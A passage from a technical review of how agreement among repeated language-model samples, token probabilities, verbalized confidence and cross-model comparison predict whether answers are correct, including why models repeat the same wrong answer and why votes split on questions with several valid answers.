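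The researchers tested part of this by running gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same token budget. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort, while verbalized confidence remained strong. They also suggest that training matters, because developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and both signals improved fastest with extra samples in mathematics. The study did not isolate the effect of training, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

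Althoubi ran a cleaner comparison using Qwen3, whose thinking mode can be switched on and off without changing the model's weights. With eight samples, agreement predicted correctness slightly better with thinking off. For the 8-billion-parameter version, agreement's AUROC on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 0.952 with thinking off and 0.918 with it on. The averages on four other benchmarks were 0.869 and 0.805. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. However, agreement was more predictive with thinking off on only three of the five individual benchmarks, and none of those differences was clear on its own. The evidence suggests that long reasoning makes agreement modestly less predictive, but agreement remains a strong signal on competition mathematics, where its AUROC is still above 0.9.

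AIME is the main exception to verbalized confidence's advantage over agreement. Agreement reached 0.826 there with two samples and 0.900 with eight, compared with 0.672 and 0.817 for verbalized confidence. Del and colleagues attribute this to unusually poor verbalized confidence on AIME, which simpler prompts improved substantially. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, however, verbalized confidence was better even on AIME, at 0.952 against 0.897 with eight samples. With only 60 problems, the estimates for gpt-oss-20b are too uncertain to show which method is better.

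Law is a less noisy exception because it has 1,101 questions. Agreement reached 0.668 with eight samples, while verbalized confidence stayed at 0.594. Neither score is good, and a developer working on legal questions would gain little from eight votes. In physics and engineering, agreement also moved slightly ahead of verbalized confidence at eight samples.

Most of these tasks are multiple-choice, which limits how well any score can do. A model that guesses will sometimes pick the right option by luck, and its lucky guesses look just like its unlucky ones. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance of guessing right. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, the fraction it knows is *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Althoubi derives the highest AUROC that a score based on the model's output can then reach:

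$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{q}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-q)\,c}{a}$$

The first term is the fraction of correct answers that the model reached without guessing. The second covers lucky guesses, which a score can rank above wrong answers only half the time. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, got 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. By this formula, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The ceiling is therefore 0.735 rather than 1, which makes the agreement score's 0.605 look less bad. The formula ignores partial knowledge, such as ruling out two options before guessing, but it shows why AUROCs from multiple-choice tests and open questions are not comparable.

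### Token uncertainty in a single answer

Token probabilities from a single sample offer another signal. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured the model's uncertainty at each token of a reasoning trace, using measures such as the entropy of the possible next tokens or the gap between the two most likely ones. They trained a simple classifier on the average and most extreme value of each measure to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

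They also tracked how the prediction changed as the classifier saw more of the trace. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, uncertainty in an early part of the trace predicted failure best, and later tokens made the prediction worse. They call this committed failure, because the model seems to settle on a wrong path early. In the other nine combinations, the full trace was usually the best predictor, a pattern they call persistent uncertainty. The distinction makes little practical difference to prediction, because stopping at the best early point in the committed cases gained only 0.013 on average.

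A direct comparison of agreement and token uncertainty drew 15 samples per GPQA Diamond question from three newer models, Gemma4-31B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. The measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the fraction of wrong answers that are flagged. Random flagging scores the failure rate rather than 0.5, so these scores are not comparable with AUROC. Agreement scored about 0.78 and token uncertainty about 0.42, but agreement took more compute because it used 15 samples and token uncertainty used only one.

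Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 for Gemma4-31B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B, but with so few wrong answers, each confidence interval includes zero. In theory, adding token uncertainty should help most with committed failures, where the model can repeat one wrong answer in every sample, but Gemma4-31B was the only committed case of the three and gained the least.

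Token uncertainty may be more useful for deciding which questions need a vote. With Gemma4-31B, a system could skip voting on the 30% of questions where the single answer looked most certain and still catch nearly every question on which the majority was wrong. For the two Qwen models, it could skip only about 20%. Developers need access to token probabilities to do this. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, Claude models exposed none, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed them only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

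The relationship between token probability and correctness can even reverse. Althoubi combined the answer token's probability with five other signals and found that, in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability pointed to a correct answer with thinking off and a wrong one with thinking on. After a long trace, the last token's probability likely reflects how firmly the reasoning has settled on an answer, right or wrong. The answer token's entropy was also an unstable predictor, and for one model its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the benchmark. Entropy computed over the votes had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models.

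Combining signals is not always worthwhile. Althoubi used MATH-500 to train a score that combines six signals, but on the four benchmarks not used in training, its AUROC was no higher than that of agreement alone.

Checks that test something other than repetition have given more promising results. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares a model's direct answer with the one it reaches in steps. For example, a model might say Eleanor Roosevelt when asked who was First Lady when World War II ended, but Bess Truman when asked first who was president at that time and then who his wife was. The mismatch suggests an error even if the model gives the same direct answer every time.

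Across twelve ordinary models and four question sets, adding this check to a three-sample agreement score raised the AUROC by 0.092 to 0.164. This improvement is large, but the test favours the check in two ways. The combined score needs the calls for both methods, while the comparison used only three samples. The test also measured how well each score predicted whether the direct answer was right, and only the new check uses that answer. Bottman and colleagues found smaller gains over a ten-sample score, but the gains were still positive on every question set. Human annotators supplied the steps for these models. In a second test on five reasoning models, the steps came from the models' own traces, and 12 of 16 comparisons showed a clear gain.

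Agreement with other models can also help predict whether an answer is correct. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that, for the older Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, agreement among 100 samples predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.653. Agreement with two larger models from other families predicted its errors better, but agreement with a typical pair of models was not a significantly better predictor.

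### What a given agreement share is worth

Even a score that ranks answers well may not work as a probability. Althoubi trained confidence scores on one family of models and applied them to another. The scores still ranked answers well in most cases, with an AUROC above 0.8 in five of six transfers, but their calibration could get much worse. A score trained on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score trained on Olmo-3. If a developer replaces the weak model in a cascade, the old threshold is therefore likely to be wrong, even if the score still ranks the new model's doubtful answers lowest.

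The accuracy that goes with a given level of agreement can also change when the questions change. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models five times on a graduate economics exam. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems cut accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%, but the consistency of answers across the five rounds barely moved, from 0.860 to 0.867, so the votes would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

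Verbalized confidence is well calibrated in some recent models and badly calibrated in others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The cheap model's calibration matters in cascades because that model makes the first judgment. Small models can be well calibrated too, as GPT-5 Nano had an error of 0.083.

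Which signal does best can also depend on the metric. On 50 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated best with correctness, while verbalized confidence gave the lowest risk across coverage levels. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

### How much the strongest models still vary

Agreement can flag errors only if a model's answers vary, and one might expect better models to vary less. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants on every repeated attempt (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to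 test AI reliability*).

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but passed an average of 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Cheaper models varied far more, and the least reliable of twelve representative models passed 18.6% of the families.

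The strongest models could therefore do these tasks but failed on some attempts, and repeated sampling can expose this kind of error. The failures must cluster on particular questions, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 answers in a family (four variants, four attempts each) right only about 61% of the time, and the observed rate was 85.8%. A vote can identify these questions, but it could do little to predict errors that were equally likely on every question.

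The benchmark probably overstates how often models vary on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. Mistakes in visual perception, commonly miscounting objects or misjudging positions, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on text, so a split vote may correctly flag an unreliable answer even when thinking for longer would do little to fix it.

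## Agreement on a wrong answer

Repeated sampling shows how often a model gives each answer, but not whether the most common answer is right. Every sample comes from the same weights and the same prompt, so a mistake the model is likely to make turns up in most of them. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with a probability of 0.9. All five of five samples give it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At least four of the five give it 92% of the time, so a system that accepts any answer with an agreement share of 0.8 or more would accept it that often.

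When the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more certain to win the vote. Voting can lower accuracy on such a question, since a single sample may occasionally be right.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. When the model's greedy answer is wrong, they draw 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and compare each with the greedy answer using the two-way entailment test. The error is self-consistent if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent if any sample differs.

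A wrong answer that the model gives with probability 0.9 would meet this strict standard only 21% of the time, so many errors that count as inconsistent would still pass a five-sample vote. However, the low temperature increases the number of errors that count as consistent, because it makes the samples more alike.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A disagreement score therefore misses a larger fraction of the errors in larger models. None of the nine was a reasoning model, so the trend may not hold for current systems.

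The researchers then tested several error-detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined correct answers with either self-consistent or inconsistent errors and measured how well each method distinguished the two groups. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
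| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy's ability to detect errors falls to about chance when the errors are self-consistent, but the definition of these errors nearly guarantees this. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, so their entropy is close to zero and correct answers can't score much lower. The other rows are more informative because the selection did not use those scores. Token probabilities and the model's judgment of its own answer also become much worse at detecting these errors, which suggests that the model is confident in them by several measures.

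A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) to predict whether an answer is wrong. For the results in the table, Tan and colleagues trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other. Their improved method adds a second model, the verifier, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A second probe scores the answer using the verifier's hidden states, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This takes one pass over the text and no extra samples.

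Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same question set. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter verifier alone reached 0.874, which is useful for developers who rely on a closed model. They can't read that model's hidden states, but they can run an open verifier over its answers. They still need answers labelled as right or wrong to train the probe.

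### How often high agreement is wrong

In a larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding examined how reliably a high agreement share indicates a correct answer in ordinary use. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, and AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and ran one of three comparisons: the nano model with the larger mini, mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or mini with the full GPT-4.1.

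Agreement predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but not strongly. The rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The full GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks.

For a system that escalates only when agreement is low, the important number is the fraction of all errors that pass the agreement threshold. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work on consistent errors did not measure this fraction. The last column below gives it for a threshold of 0.8, calculated from Ding's figures for GPQA.

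| Model | Majority answer correct | Questions with agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Fraction of all errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more often than mini's, but its answers were no more accurate. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time, and escalating every question with agreement below 80% would have caught only 29% of its errors. In Ding's simulation, a cascade that used agreement to route questions between the models scored at least four points below always using mini.

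The 48% comes from a very hard exam on which GPT-4.1 got fewer than half the answers right. On easier questions the rate has to be lower. If a model gets 95% of answers right and reaches the threshold on 77% of questions, at most 6.5% of the answers that reach it can be wrong.

Many of the errors recurred across participants. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question, meaning that agreement was at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples were correct. On 50% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for at least one participant. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted through some changes in wording. However, each question averaged only 2.5 participants per condition, so "every participant" often means two or three people.

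Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, shuffled the options twice and drew 50 new samples each time. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there, although D was correct a quarter of the time in the original order. With only 48 questions, the confidence intervals for the accuracies overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

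Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on three Claude models. With ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers with that level of agreement were wrong, and its overall accuracy was 63%, compared with 58% for Opus. Ding could not control the temperature or switch off the models' internal reasoning, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1.

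The audit has other limits. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, and the main study included no reasoning models. The participants did not record which version of each model they used, although a rerun with fixed versions on 48 questions again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 than for mini (0.89 compared with 0.82) at the same accuracy. Some answer keys are doubtful. On one question the listed answer is B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. If D is correct, the study counted agreement on a right answer as a failure.

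The average error rate isn't enough for medical questions, because some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions on which a radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm. They compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote in eight models, using 20 samples for six models and fewer for two DeepSeek models. When the models had no reference material, voting raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

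The samples also agreed strongly on most of the remaining high-risk errors. On 6.9% of the questions, about three quarters of the high-risk errors, the models gave a dangerous wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. Confidence here is a rescaled vote entropy that equals 1 when all samples agree. Across a wider panel of 34 models, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors, so a threshold that caught most high-risk errors would also escalate many correct answers.

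### Why models repeat a wrong answer

Tan and colleagues did not determine the causes, but suggested misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. The best evidence so far concerns post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant.

Agreement works well as a confidence score in many base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. When 70% of a base model's short answers had the same meaning, that answer was right about 70% of the time. A base model with this property is rarely wrong when all its samples agree.

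One proposed explanation is that miscalibration would increase the base model's training loss. If 70% of its samples agreed on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by making those answers slightly less likely. Training should remove this mismatch as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, and the tuned models were no longer reliably calibrated. Chain of thought broke the calibration even in base models, which fits the explanation because a model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

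*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The tuned versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Tuned models also gave more correct answers above this threshold, but errors increased by a much larger factor. For Mistral-7B, 4% of the base model's high-probability answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the tuned model's.

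When the researchers drew ten new samples for each question, the tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. The chat format explains only part of the change. When three models were tested with the same plain prompt for both versions, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-probability errors. Supervised fine-tuning first reduced the variety of answers, and preference training, which rewards the answers people prefer, then widened the gap between the top token and the alternatives.

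Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. The 0.51 figure is unlikely to hold in general, because semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well in the tuned models of similar size that Tan and colleagues tested.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's output distribution narrowed steadily during training, mainly because the model became more confident on examples that earned high rewards. This narrowing can do harm on questions that the model gets wrong, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer distinct answers than in the base model even on questions that the trained model had not solved.

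Long reasoning has a similar effect without any change to the weights. Althoubi compared Qwen3's wrong answers with its thinking mode on and off, using the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong samples and *nₐ* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. For the wrong answers 40, 40, 40 and 45, the index is 6/12, or 0.5. Switching thinking on raised the index in all ten comparisons across model sizes and benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on competition mathematics and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA. Thinking also reduced the fraction of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its wrong samples are more likely to agree with each other.

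False statements in the training data are a plausible cause, but the evidence comes from artificial tests. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model in this test, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability shared between it and all possible false ones. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so the model did not favor it. A consistent misconception can therefore survive training that partly cancels out random mistakes. In a separate experiment, however, the model favored the truth over one false rule, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

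Larger models can also learn false claims planted in their training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and then asked about the planted claims directly. The models gave the false answer between 95.8% and 100% of the time, so a vote would have accepted it. A misconception in the data is therefore enough to cause a repeated error, but the study doesn't show how many repeated errors in ordinary models arise this way.

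*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a base model makes errors even when its training text is entirely correct. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model that has to guess a birthday would probably give different dates in different samples, but post-training may then make it give the same date each time. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, though nobody has traced individual errors through both stages of training.

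A bias toward certain option positions can explain only some of the repeated errors in multiple-choice tests. Tan and colleagues found self-consistent errors in free-text answers, which have no option positions. The bias also can't explain why errors on GPQA are more concentrated in thinking mode, because Althoubi used the same weights and questions in both modes.

### Changing the prompt

If all samples share a mistake because they share a prompt, changing the prompt may expose it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from paraphrasing the question and how much from random token choice. Paraphrasing accounted for more of the variation in Llama 2's chat version than in its base version, and it did little to improve the base version's calibration. Paraphrases therefore seem most useful for tuned models, whose repeated samples are also the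 least informative.

Rewording a question cannot expose a mistaken belief that the model holds under every wording. Many of GPT-4.1's errors recurred across the different prompts that Ding's participants wrote. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options is an easy way to remove one source of false agreement. In Ding's test, the majority vote chose the same content under all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for mini. A system that escalated questions when the vote changed with the order would escalate 44% of GPT-4.1's questions. Ding does not report how many of these the model got wrong, so it's unclear whether this would be a better trigger than a split vote.

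Telling the model to be careful works poorly. When Huang and colleagues instructed a tuned Llama model to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept just 65.2% of its correct answers. A vote over ten samples removed 6.8% of the confident errors and kept 97.4% of the correct answers. Developers who can change preference training, rather than only use a finished model, can limit how far it widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. This removed up to 35.3% of the confident errors after eight passes over the training data, but only 2.4% after one pass.

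Adding relevant facts to the prompt can make a much larger difference. When Wind and colleagues gave their 34 models a clinician's short explanation, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and dangerous high-confidence errors fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is an upper limit. Retrieving passages from a radiology website lowered the rate of dangerous high-confidence errors only to 5.7%. A system that retrieved and reasoned in several steps was more accurate, but left the rate at 8.0%. Retrieved text can therefore make a model more confident in a wrong answer as well as a right one.

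### Comparing answers from different models

Different models have different weights and training histories, so they may not repeat each other's mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built a score on this idea that needs only the text of the answers. They sample answers from the model under test and from several others, and use embeddings to measure how similar each pair of answers is. Let *s*_self be the average similarity among the model's own samples and *s*_other the average similarity between its samples and those of the other models. They define three quantities:

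$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - s_{\text{self}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{other}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - s_{\text{other}}$$

Total uncertainty is the sum of the other two. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date in every sample, so *s*_self is 1 and the disagreement among its own samples is 0. If the other models give different dates and *s*_other is 0.3, the total is 0.7 and the system can flag the answer. If they all give the same wrong date, the total is 0 and the system misses the error.

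Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, they always used ten samples, either all from one model or two from each of the five. On average over the five models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than a model's own disagreement on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions in a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German to English. The AUROC also rose for larger commercial models on short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

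Comparing a model's answers with other models' answers was most informative when the model's own samples agreed, and became less so as they disagreed more. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement between samples, wrong answers differed significantly more from the other models' answers than correct ones did. A cascade that calls a second model only after a split vote therefore skips the comparison on the questions where it would help most.

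Cross-model disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer. If there are many good answers, as in summarization, models can differ without any of them being wrong. Disagreement is also misleading when models are good at different questions, because a correct answer can then be flagged for differing from the other models' mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common human misconceptions, to variety among valid answers. Shared misconceptions may also limit the gains on TruthfulQA, since models that learned the same false belief would agree on it.

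How much a second model helps therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistake, and the results of two of the studies seem to conflict on this. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on the GPQA questions that both models in each pair got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 questions, Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Each model's habit of choosing certain options would lead to expected match rates of only 27% to 38%. The excess was statistically clear for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

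Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, while Ding left them out. GPT-4.1 got roughly half of the 46 shared questions wrong, and each Claude model gave the same wrong answer on about 25% to 40% of those. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to give the same error in every sample. Their questions had free-text answers, which allow more different errors than multiple-choice questions with three incorrect options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would make such studies easier to compare. It pairs each of five samples from one model with each of five from another, drops the pairs in which both are right, and computes how often the remaining pairs contain the same wrong answer.

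Other studies suggest that different models' wrong answers often overlap substantially, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question with three incorrect options, they chose the same one more than a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. Overlap was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If overlap keeps rising with accuracy, the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found between two older models may understate the problem for stronger ones.

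In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Wind and colleagues also found that, in groups of three models without reference material, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the radiology questions.

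Shared errors also occur when models can answer with any number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and measured how strongly their errors correlated. The correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models, so most of the error was shared even across models. *N* answers whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.65.

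## Disagreement on questions that are not hard

A vote can also split on a question that the model handles well. The question may be ambiguous, it may have many right answers, or the program that counts the votes may treat one answer as several. If a system escalates in these cases, the extra computation cannot improve the result. For example, it cannot show which city called Albany a user meant.

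### Uncertainty in the question

Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives two medical examples. The question of which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has only one right answer, insulin, so varied answers show a gap in the model's knowledge. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so a model with good knowledge of the subject may still name different ones.

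They write total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *p* is the model's distribution over answers and *p*\* is a reference distribution over the valid ones. If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and a split vote does indicate a problem. For example, if the leading answer has probability 0.4, the right answer has probability at most 0.4, so the epistemic part is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

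This reasoning fails when several answers are right. Tomov and colleagues estimated *p*\* from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, they got 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that splits its samples in the same proportions has a vote entropy of 0.63 but no epistemic uncertainty. If it splits the same way when asked which of the two is the younger sister, its epistemic uncertainty is 1.1, because only Anna is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the answer distribution alone can distinguish such cases.

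In tests on six models, semantic entropy correctly ranked pairs of single-answer trivia questions by epistemic uncertainty 73% to 91% of the time. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, it was correct only 52% to 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. However, the measure of epistemic uncertainty used in these tests is stricter than most applications need. A model that always names Elsa counts as badly wrong because it gives no probability to Anna, which is also a valid answer, yet a user would accept all its answers.

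Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, ran a more practical test that counted any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, the first question has one right answer, the second accepts any of several answers (for example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out a detail needed to answer it. For the third question, they counted a request for clarification as correct and a direct answer as an error.

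The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models. This ratio measures how much accuracy improves as a system discards its least confident answers. It is 0 if the system discards answers at random and 1 if it discards all the wrong answers first.

| Score | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, with underspecified questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
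| Consistency between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The scores in the last two columns fell for opposite reasons. If a question has five equally likely valid answers, each gets about a fifth of the votes, so a correct answer looks like a guess. On underspecified questions, the models tended to pick one interpretation and repeat it, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. Asking the models for their confidence instead of counting votes did not solve the problem with multiple valid answers, since verbalized confidence held up for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B. None of the five models was a reasoning model.

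The older study *MAQA* (2024) also found that ambiguous questions hurt uncertainty scores less than questions with several valid answers, because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. A system that escalates on disagreement therefore probably wastes more calls on requests such as "name an example" than on ambiguous questions, where the ambiguity more often goes unnoticed.

Ambiguity makes samples disagree on some questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of how many levels Pac-Man has, where both 256 (all levels) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of a wrong answer, while a version that also estimated the question's ambiguity gave 0.0%. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA,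 a set of trivia questions, adding the ambiguity estimate raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.641 to 0.761. The gain was much smaller, from 0.787 to 0.813, when the predictor already combined six uncertainty measures.

Ambiguous questions can also be hard. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a dataset built to study ambiguity, and accepted any plausible answer. This should favor ambiguous questions, but the model answered 49.7% of them correctly, compared with 54.8% of the unambiguous ones. A split vote on an ambiguous question can therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as ambiguity.

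### One answer counted as several

When a program fails to group equivalent answers, it can split the vote even if every sample agrees, and it can change which answer wins. Suppose three samples give the distance between Henry's stops as "25", "twenty-five" and "25 miles", and two give "40". A program that compares exact strings counts one vote for each of the first three and two for 40, so it returns 40. A program that strips units can also add a vote to the wrong answer, by counting "40 km", which is about 25 miles, as a vote for 40. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues suspect that different wordings of the same action split the vote when a web agent did worse with more samples.

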